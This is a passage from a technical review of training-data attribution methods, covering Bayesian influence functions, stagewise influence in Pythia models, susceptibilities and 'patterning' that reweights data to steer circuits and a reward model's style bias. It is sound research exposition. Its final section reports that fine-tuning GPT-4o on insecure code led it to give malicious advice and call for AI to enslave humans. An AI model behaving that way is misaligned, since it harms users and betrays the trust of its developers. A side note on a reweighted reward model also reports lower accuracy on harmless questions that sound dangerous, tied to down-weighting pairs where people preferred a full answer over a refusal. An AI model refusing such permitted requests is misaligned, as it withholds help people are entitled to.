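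Since theory gives no guarantee, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians can calculate the exact LLC. The largest had about 100 million weights. Every sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size. For plain SGLD, though, many runs diverged at just those step sizes, and at the most degenerate solutions it consistently underestimated the LLC. A variant that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, RMSProp-SGLD, was accurate over a wider range. It also fails visibly when the step is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number. Why local sampling works at all remains an open problem. (Hoogland is also an author of the BIF paper, so this criticism comes partly from the method's own developers.)

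Speed is another concern. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that SGLD-based LLC estimates need many passes through the data before the sampler settles. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each chain had 100 draws with batches of 1,024 images, or about two passes.

The settings differed widely between the BIF experiments. In the normal approximation, $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is the equivalent damping on the average loss.

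| Experiment | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Equivalent damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet examples | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M fine-tuning | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Pythia cost comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 |

For EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, the damping was $10^{-8}$. It isn't clear why the two methods agreed so closely in that test, since in theory they describe very different neighbourhoods of the trained network.

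Kreer and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a principled way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which are part of the posterior's definition and not just sampler settings. They used RMSProp-SGLD and report that on CIFAR-10 the LDS was stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampled losses had levelled off. Their main reply is that better samplers can reduce sampling error without changing the BIF, whereas the error from EK-FAC's simplified curvature would remain even with unlimited data. That is true in principle, but the wide search on Pythia-14M didn't close the gap, so for language models the reply is still a prediction.

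They also suggest using the settings to choose a resolution. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scored images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Both could be right if oranges help a classifier recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling lemons from oranges. They propose testing this in future work by varying $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the same image.

### Distributions over training runs

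Training is random, which is another reason to average over many networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. The usual scores, including the LDS, use only the mean outcome.

Removing a training example can change the distribution of predictions across training runs without moving the mean much. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing its neighbour had a larger effect on the distribution because predictions then varied far more between runs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified images whose removal should make the runs more consistent while hardly changing the average, and retraining confirmed this. They also defend leave-one-out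 tests, whose results often differ from those of influence functions. They attribute the difference to noise between runs rather than a basic conflict between the two methods.

They also give a justification for influence functions that doesn't assume a single best solution. Let $r$ be the rate at which the weights change as training gives less weight to example $z$. With full-batch gradient descent and step size $\eta$, each training step updates it by

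$$r \leftarrow (I - \eta H)\,r + \eta\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

$r$ stops changing when $Hr = \nabla \ell(z)$, which is the influence function again. For the 6 in the three-point example, starting at the optimum with $\eta = 0.5$, $r$ goes from 0 to $-1.5$, $-2.25$ and $-2.625$, approaching $-3$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that ordinary training with random batches approaches the same limit, apart from a component in the flat directions, provided that training converges to a local minimum and the example doesn't push the weights along those directions. When they trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between this step-by-step calculation and the influence function reached about 90% late in training. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, neural models rarely train to convergence, so the limit is a weaker justification for using influence functions on language models.

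Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case of this framework that measures shifts in the mean. The same draws could also be used to estimate shifts in the variance of $f$, whose derivative is $-\text{Cov}(\ell, (f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2)$. For the three data points without localization, this gives $-1/9$, the exact rate at which an extra copy narrows the posterior.

But the two approaches average over different networks. Different seeds can lead to distant solutions with different internal circuits, while the local posterior stays close to one trained network. If a group of examples determines whether a network memorizes or generalizes, as in the experiments on grokking, the difference would appear between training runs, and the BIF could miss it entirely even with a perfect sampler.

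## At which stage of training does an example matter?

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues compute the Bayesian influence function (BIF) at checkpoints throughout training to find out whether an example that helps early can harm later. They call this stagewise data attribution. At early checkpoints, the model has not yet trained on many of the examples. For those examples, the BIF measures the effect of introducing them rather than repeating them.

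### Influence during a change of phase

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect an example's influence to change during training. In a model with a single best solution, more data narrows the posterior smoothly around that solution. In a neural network, more data can instead move the posterior, sometimes abruptly, from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one. For example, with a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the simple solution's probability falls from about 98% at 8,700 samples to 3% at 9,500. Lee and colleagues call the regions around the two solutions "phases".

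While the posterior covers both phases, the covariance between two examples' losses has an extra part. Write $\pi$ for the probability of the first phase, and $d_i$ for how much higher the average loss on example $i$ is in the first phase than in the second. In the first phase, the average loss on $i$ is above its overall average by $(1-\pi)d_i$, and in the second it is below by $\pi d_i$. The covariance of these averages for examples $i$ and $j$ is therefore

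$$\pi(1-\pi)^2 d_i d_j + (1-\pi)\pi^2 d_i d_j = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j.$$

Adding the covariance inside each phase gives the total:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi\,\text{Cov}_1(\ell_i,\ell_j) + (1-\pi)\,\text{Cov}_2(\ell_i,\ell_j)}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

If one example's average loss differs by 2 between the phases and the other's differs by 1, the between-phase part is 0.5 when the probability is split evenly and 0.18 when it is split 90 to 10. It falls to zero once the posterior has settled in one phase.

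The BIF is the negative of this covariance, so two examples help each other through the transition if both of their losses fall, and harm each other if one falls and the other rises. The between-phase part can also reverse the sign of the total covariance. Suppose the covariance within each phase is $-0.3$. At a 90 to 10 split between the phases, the total is $-0.12$, so the influence is $+0.12$ and the example harms. At an even split the total is $+0.2$ and the example helps, but at 10 to 90 the total is $-0.12$ again and the example harms.

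Lee and colleagues predict from this that influence can change sign during training and can peak at transitions, especially for examples on which the two phases disagree. The peak is not guaranteed, because the within-phase part of the influence may change at the same time.

### A network that learns a hierarchy

They tested both predictions on an existing model of how networks learn categories. A two-layer linear network receives one of eight items, such as dog, cat, sparrow or pine, and must output which of 15 features the item has. Some features belong to all the items, some only to animals, and some only to mammals.

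The network learns the broadest distinctions first, and the theory of linear networks explains why. Each distinction has a strength $s$ in the data, which is a singular value of the matrix that relates items to features. Starting from a small value $g_0$, the strength that the network has learned after time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g_0},$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. With $g_0 = 0.001$, a distinction of strength 4 is half learned at $1.04\tau$ and one of strength 2 at $1.90\tau$. Distinctions that involve more of the items are stronger, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates mammals from birds.

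While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, examples of dogs help it learn about sparrows, since both are animals, but harm its learning about pines. Later, when the network has to distinguish mammals from birds, examples of dogs harm its learning about sparrows too. This harm is greatest when the network's internal representations of mammals and birds move apart.

Lee and colleagues also obtained similar curves by differentiating the equations for the network's learning with respect to the weight of a single item, and by retraining the network without the item "dog" (leave-one-out retraining). The BIF curves they show use the sampler settings that best matched the retraining, which partly explains the close agreement. The sign changes don't depend on those settings, because they also appear in the retraining results.

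In a further test, they removed dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, starting at different points in training. The loss on cat rose most when dog was removed around epoch 3,000 and fell most when it was removed around epoch 6,000, which matches the lowest and highest points of dog's influence curve. For sparrow, which shares only the broader category with dog, the critical period came earlier. They measured the loss only while dog was missing, so the test shows that an example's immediate effect depends on timing, but not whether a brief removal makes a lasting difference.

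### Influence through Pythia's training

For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues sorted the tokens of 600 short passages into classes, including left delimiters such as opening brackets, right delimiters, parts of words, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the passage. They averaged the normalised BIF (the loss correlation with its sign reversed) over all pairs of tokens from two classes, excluding pairs of identical tokens.

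The helpful influence of induction-pattern tokens on each other began to increase at around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues interpret step 128 as the beginning of the induction circuit, but many token pairs that recur in a passage are also common in text generally. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia models' performance on text generated from bigram frequencies peaked between steps 64 and 256, so the early increase in influence could come from learning common pairs rather than from an induction circuit.

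A second experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of Pythia-14M, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence using strings of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two strings shared a token, so only the repetition could connect them. The correlation between losses on the second halves of different strings rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while correlations involving the first halves stayed low. The prefix-matching scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise slightly before the correlation did, so the BIF detected the transition, but not in advance.

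Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other, increasingly so as the model learned to tell them apart. When Lee and colleagues separated the delimiters by type, they found that matching opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other again, but parentheses did not. The model may first learn that brackets are a kind of token, then which way they face, and then which ones pair up, though no retraining experiment has tested this explanation.

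### Changing the data at different times

Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment for induction. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction-pattern tokens by four during one window of 500 steps. All runs had the same starting weights and data order. In the run without upweighting, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

Upweighting in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Upweighting in a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference, except that the score stayed high for longer after its peak. In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score rose rapidly, and heads formed as early as step 5,000. In the ordinary run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that, so it indicated when the extra weight would help.

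This is the best evidence that a language model's response to the same kind of data changes during training. But it comes from a single initialization. There was also no control run with extra weight on random tokens, so some of the early damage may have come from distorting the loss while the model was still learning basic statistics, rather than from an effect specific to induction.

Other data can be most useful at the start. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested a set of abstract training data at different points in a language model's training. The data improved later question answering most when the model trained on them before any natural language. They helped less when inserted during language pretraining, and gave no average improvement when added afterwards. Adding three more rounds of the abstract data later in pretraining had mixed effects. There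 is evidently no one best time for all data, so the best time for a given ability has to be found by experiment.

### Adding up influence over the whole run

Older methods also follow an example through training, but usually reduce the result to one number. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If training uses one example at a time, each step changes the loss on a query by some amount, and these amounts add up exactly to the total change over the run. TracIn credits each amount to the example used at that step. The practical version approximates the changes with gradients at $k$ saved checkpoints:

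$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)^\top \nabla L(q,\theta_i),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. A positive score means that the example helps, which is the reverse of the BIF when the measured quantity is a loss.

Lee and colleagues point out that a score summed over checkpoints may be accurate and still hide an example's part in a particular stage. An example whose terms at two checkpoints are $+4$ and $-3$ scores 1, the same as an example that contributes 0.5 each time. The separate terms are still available and can be informative. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

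TracIn ignores what later training does to an earlier update. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) present in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, takes this into account. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ shrinks any earlier change to the weights by a factor of $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, about 90% of the change survives if the curvature is 0.01, but less than 1% survives if it is 0.5. For two segments, the example's effect on the final weights is

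$$\Delta\theta_{\text{final}} = e^{-\eta_2 K_2 \sigma_2}\,\Delta\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_2,$$

where $\Delta\theta_1$ and $\Delta\theta_2$ are the changes that the example causes within each segment. These can also cancel when added, but researchers can read them separately.

Even individually, the terms don't correspond to points on a BIF curve. The first term estimates how early training on dog affects the finished network's loss on sparrow. The BIF at an early checkpoint describes the effect on the network at that checkpoint, and later training may erase that effect.

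Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other methods on regression, image and text tasks, using six checkpoints and three segments. With attribution scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn and influence functions. It had a clear advantage when training stopped early or used two datasets in sequence. This is expected, because ordinary influence functions assume that the final weights are optimal for all the data. The largest model tested was a 120-million-parameter GPT-2.

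*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides training more finely. It estimates how the final model would differ if training had skipped an example at the one step where it was used. In Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of its usual corpus, influence on the final loss was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end.

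They attribute the high early influence to large gradients that soon shrink, and the low influence afterwards to redundancy. For example, a text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it. To test whether this pattern is useful in practice, they selected training batches by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing it throughout. However, they checked the individual scores against leave-one-out retraining only on a small digit classifier.

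A text can affect development and still have little influence on the final loss. For example, a repetitive file from the middle of training could make an induction head form sooner but be redundant by the end. In Chen, Luo and Pan's deletion runs, the head formed late but usually reached a similar score, which shows how this can happen.

### Influential texts from every interval

Chen and colleagues found that influential texts and their scores were spread evenly over the window in which an induction head forms, which seems to contradict the idea of critical periods. They also replaced the influential texts in steps 1,400–1,500 of Pythia-14M's training with influential texts from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. The head developed further with any of these replacements than with random ones, by more than three standard errors.

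The swap test varied where the texts came from but kept the time of training on them fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues' upweighting test varied when the model trained on the same kind of text. The two results are compatible because useful texts can occur throughout the corpus while the model responds to them strongly only at certain times. One would also expect an even spread from shuffled data, in which XML files turn up at about the same rate throughout.

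The even scores provide little evidence about whether the model's response changes. Chen and colleagues describe the influential texts as uniform across the "entire training trajectory", but for this model they scored only the texts from steps 1,000 to 1,999. Their algorithm takes a single set of weights as input. If they scored all the texts in an interval with the same weights, the scores could show differences between texts but not changes in the model.

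How the head forms is still disputed. Chen and colleagues propose that influence accumulates until the head appears. If so, extra induction data should help whenever the model receives it, but in Lee and colleagues' earliest windows it had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test additions that early. In Pythia-14M, for example, they inserted texts at step 900, and the head's score rose steeply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. Inserting the same texts at many steps, with several seeds and matched random texts, would show whether the early harm is general.

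### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theory describes Bayesian learning, but gradient descent moves a single network along a continuous path. That network may stay near a simple solution long after the posterior would favour another, or never reach the other one. The number of training steps is also a different quantity from the number of samples $n$ in the theory. Lee and colleagues say the main gap in their theory is the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. They derive predictions from the Bayesian theory and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

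The paper's tests support its predictions more strongly than its proposed explanation for them. The between-phase part of the covariance exists only if the sampled weights cover both phases, but the sampler stays near one checkpoint. In the hierarchy experiment, the BIF generally matched retraining best when localization was strong, which is when the samples are least likely to reach a second phase. A damped influence function, which describes only one neighbourhood of the weights, showed a similar pattern over time, as did the calculation based on the network's learning equations.

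The change in dog's influence on sparrow, from helpful to harmful, may therefore reflect only which distinction the network is learning at the time. It doesn't require a posterior divided between two phases. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the weights sampled at a transition fall into two groups, and whether the difference between the groups accounts for the peak in influence.

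## Can a wanted internal structure be produced by reweighting data?

Lee and colleagues could choose by hand which tokens to upweight because they already knew which tokens an induction head predicts. For most internal structures, nobody knows which data to change. In a method called patterning, researchers measure how each part of a trained network responds to each piece of data, choose the response they want, and solve for the change in the data that should produce it.

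### How one head responds to one token

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the measurement, which they call the susceptibility. It describes one component $C$ of the network, such as an attention head. Keep every weight outside $C$ at its trained value, let the weights inside $C$ vary under the local posterior, and write $\phi_C$ for the resulting rise in the average loss $L$. Then mix a small fraction $h$ of other data into the training distribution. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes:

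$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0}.$$

As with the Bayesian influence function (BIF), this derivative equals a covariance, so estimating it takes no retraining. If the added data consist of a single token $y$ in context $x$, with loss $\ell_{xy}$, then

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big).$$

The BIF for a query has the same form but measures the loss on the query instead of the loss from varying one component. The average of $\phi_C$ is proportional to the component's local learning coefficient (LLC). A positive susceptibility therefore means, to first order, that more weight on the token would make the component more complex, as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*.

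Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign of the susceptibility in terms of predictions. The susceptibility is negative when changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, which suggests that the head supports this continuation. They interpret a positive value as evidence that the head opposes it.

| Token | Loss at first setting | Loss at second setting | Susceptibility |
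|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the head | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Unaffected by the head | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Opposed by the head | 5 | 1 | +3 |

The unaffected token gets a positive value because the formula compares each token with the average. A positive susceptibility may therefore mean only that the head matters less to this token than to most. Baker and colleagues base their reading on the term $-\text{Cov}(\phi_C, \ell_{xy})$, which is zero for the unaffected token. But before analysing the results they subtract each head's mean over all tokens, which restores the comparison with the average. They also found no simple relation between their notion of suppression and the more common one, a component's direct effect on a token's logit.

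### The matrix of tokens and heads

Repeating the measurement for many tokens and every head gives a response matrix, with one row per token and one column per head. Elliott and Murfet (2026) use a simulated magnet in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* to illustrate how such a matrix can reveal hidden structure. The magnet is a grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. It has three regions, with a wall between two of them. They calculated the covariance between each of six spins and the total magnetization of each region. It was between 25 and 41 for a spin and its own region, but only 0 or 1 when the wall separated the spin from the region. Someone who had only these numbers could work out where the wall was.

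Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in a response matrix. Each principal component gives every token a score and every head a score, and the product of a token's score and a head's score is the component's contribution to that entry of the matrix. They applied this method to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model whose stages of development Hoogland and colleagues had described.

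| Principal component | Variance explained, layer 0 | Variance explained, layer 1 | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word starts and spaces against word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction patterns against word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against other tokens |

All heads had similar scores on the first component, which Baker and colleagues interpret as the division of text into words. The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four models they trained with different random seeds. The third partly corresponded to heads that earlier experiments had linked to bracket matching.

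The variance explained by a component is a poor guide to its importance. All the heads affect the same loss, so a token whose prediction is easy to disturb tends to have a strong response in every head. This could account for much of the first component. The induction circuit, probably the best-understood mechanism in the model, appears in a component that explains less than 2% of the variance. Baker and colleagues could recognise it because earlier work had identified its heads by disabling them. It would be much harder to tell a small but meaningful component from noise if the structure were unknown.

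Principal components must also be orthogonal, which forces unrelated things into the same component. The second component contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model, and induction patterns with word endings, rather than representing the circuit alone.

### Clusters of tokens with similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. They subtracted each token's mean over the heads to remove the dominant component, which is the response that all heads share. They then linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out.

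This produced 510 clusters, many of which separated different uses of the same token. An opening bracket in a function call such as $f(x)$ belonged to a different cluster from one before a multiple-choice option such as (a). Different tokens could also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w did when they were variables after a multiplication sign. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

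Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found in Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature activated unusually strongly on a cluster's tokens and only weakly on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. They warn against reading too much into this rate, partly because several SAE features can be active on one token, whereas their method assigns each token to at most one cluster. The two sets of results also come from different models. The overlap is still useful evidence that susceptibilities detect recognisable patterns, because SAEs use activations and susceptibilities use changes in the weights. It doesn't show that each cluster has its own mechanism. Showing that would require disabling parts of the network and checking which clusters' tokens it then predicts less well.

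The clusters remained fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models probably respond to more patterns, so the lower count may mean that the method works less well at that size. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

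### Working backwards from structure to data

So far the matrix predicts structure from data. Wang and Murfet turn it round in *Patterning*. Write $dh$ for a small change in the weights of the training data and $d\mu$ for the resulting changes in the averages of $\phi_C$. With one row per head and one column per token, and ignoring a constant factor,

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu.$$

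Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in structure.

In the simplest case, there are two structures and two kinds of data, and each kind affects only one structure:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \chi^{\dagger} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first structure by 1 takes a data change of 0.5, while raising the second by 1 takes a change of 2 because its coupling is weaker. The weaker coupling also makes the calculated change more sensitive to measurement error. If both couplings are underestimated by 0.1, the calculated changes become 0.53 and 2.5, which are 5% and 25% too large.

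Any response matrix splits into independent pairs like these, each with a coupling strength $\sigma_k$, a pattern $u_k$ over the heads and a pattern $v_k$ over the tokens. The solution is then

$$dh = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\langle u_k, d\mu\rangle\, v_k.$$

The variance a principal component explains is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. Based on the percentages Baker and colleagues report, the second component would need a data change about 7 times as large as the first would in layer 0, and 16 times as large in layer 1. If the wanted change is orthogonal to every $u_k$, no reweighting of the data will produce it.

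The equation holds for very small changes to a Bayesian posterior. It may not hold for training with gradient descent on substantially different data, so only retraining can show whether the method works.

### Suppressing and speeding up induction heads

Wang and Murfet first targeted the second principal component in the same 3-million-parameter architecture. For a single component, the solution is to weight each token according to its score on that component. They gave tokens scoring above 0 their normal weight in the loss, and tokens scoring below −2, mostly induction patterns, a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models in each condition for about 20,000 steps, repeating the data because they had scores for only about 4,000 steps' worth.

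With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed similarly, even though the intervention reweighted only the loss on tokens that the circuit helps to predict.

In the model with a weight of 0, the change extended beyond the circuit to the heads' responses to word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. All three altered weightings raised the model's loss on ordinary text.

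These results show that the second component identifies data that matter to the circuit, and they are stronger evidence of this than the component's resemblance to induction patterns. They are weaker evidence that the susceptibilities were worth calculating, because Şahin and colleagues also suppressed induction heads using only a simple rule about repeated pairs. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. A comparison with weights based on a count of repeated pairs would show whether the calculation improves on a simpler method.

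The speed-up also seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that very early upweighting did harm. But they upweighted only briefly, while Wang and Murfet kept the weight high throughout, so the later benefit could have outweighed any early harm.

### Choosing between two ways to check brackets

The second experiment is a harder test because it concerns which algorithm a network learns. Small transformers had to decide whether strings of up to 40 parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by just checking whether the numbers were equal. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

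Both rules reach essentially zero training loss, so in Bayesian learning, which one is favoured depends on their LLCs. If the counting rule's LLC is higher by $\Delta\lambda$, the odds in favour of the nesting rule after $n$ examples are roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 0.1 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1. One can therefore favour a rule by adding data that raise the other rule's LLC.

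Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of the whole network to 1,024 training strings in 30 trained models. They averaged the results over the three models that best followed the nesting rule, and separately over three that followed the counting rule. When the two rows of the matrix are at right angles and have equal length, the pseudo-inverse reduces to a difference:

$$dh \propto \chi^{\text{count}} - \chi^{\text{nest}}.$$

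Strings with a large positive difference should favour the nesting rule, and strings with a large negative difference should favour the counting rule. They looked at the most extreme strings and found two recognisable types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". They had high susceptibility in the nesting models.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and for most of their length they have closed more than they have opened, as in "))()". They had high susceptibility in the counting models.

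Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 new strings of the first type and 19,000 of the second, and put several copies of each into two modified training sets, in place of other incorrect strings. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives a network no direct evidence about which rule is right. They trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
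|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Rises for the nesting rule | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for the counting rule | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Rises for the counting rule | Fell for both, much more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

The first dataset worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The second also moved the models towards nesting, as intended. It was supposed to do this by making the counting rule more complex, but it made the nesting rule simpler instead, and the gap between the LLCs still shifted in favour of nesting.

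Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data were too large a change for a linear approximation. Another possible explanation is that "almost equal" strings are easy cases for the nesting rule. A network that checks nesting can reject "))()" at the first symbol, but it has to follow "(())))" almost to the end. Wang and Murfet also departed from the calculated solution. The most extreme strings that favoured nesting were correctly nested ones with no obvious pattern, so they chose the incorrect strings, which were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. They used four copies of each, which made the training data less varied. Adding as many copies of random incorrect strings would show how much of the fall in LLC came from repetition.

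The second dataset may have had a smaller effect because it added a much more common kind of string. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 3,700 are "almost equal", the kind in the second dataset, and only 500 are "almost nested", the kind in the first.

The experiment is strong evidence that data can select an algorithm, because it used many models and the shift in behaviour was large. The evidence for the theory is mixed, because one of the two predictions about the LLC failed. A researcher who had looked only at the accuracies would have counted both predictions as successes.

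### Later tests

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers use it to train language models on human preferences. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with pairs of answers. In Easy pairs the better answer is longer or more formatted, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the worse answer is longer or more formatted.

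Wang and colleagues chose a target that would raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained with five seeds. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those pairs. They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five subject areas.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Target with 3 losses | Target with 15 losses |
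|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate benchmark) | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simpler target, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs. The model evidently relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content. Another method, which suppresses an SAE's formatting features without retraining, raised accuracy on Hard pairs by up to 13.2 points in a different reward model.

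The most informative result came from investigating a side effect: accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 44.1 points for questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When they restored the weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard pairs remained. Retraining thus supported attributing much of the fall to a small, identifiable group of examples.

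The same data weights also raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Reusing the weights can avoid repeating the susceptibility calculation, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The reweighting was again far too large for the linear theory, so Wang and colleagues used the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change and chose its size by trial. They used the plain pseudo-inverse, although Elliott and Murfet had warned that a good estimate of a matrix can have a poor pseudo-inverse.

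The targets here were benchmark losses, not heads or circuits, so the result shows that patterning can change a large model's behaviour, but not that researchers can choose what forms inside it. A smaller test by Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, has the same limit. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities at squares that had to be filled to complete the path suggested that models would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids. Models retrained on mostly sparse grids did learn it faster, and those retrained on mostly dense grids learned it more slowly.

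Elliott and colleagues came closer to an internal target with a small agent that learns to find cheese in a grid. Changing where the agent started in training affected which directions of travel stood out in its susceptibilities. As a separate check, they tried to steer the agent off course by altering its activations, and found it harder on average to steer it away from the directions that stood out.

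For language models with a billion parameters, the usual samples may not describe the trained network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found that standard settings moved each of Pythia-1B's weights by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings tight enough to preserve the predictions gave samples that reflected only the pull towards the starting point, not the data. The study therefore measured the curvature of the loss directly, for each head and MLP at 154 checkpoints, using a bracket-matching task. Changes in curvature correlated with changes in how much the task depended on each part (median 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. As in the 3-million-parameter model, researchers would have to separate a single head's response from the shared response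 before they could use that head's response as a target.

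## Can activation directions predict what fine-tuning data will teach?

Patterning starts with a desired change in the model and calculates new weights for the data. Developers often have the reverse problem, where they have a fine-tuning dataset and need to know what else it will teach. The side effects can extend far beyond the dataset's subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice and calls for AI to enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

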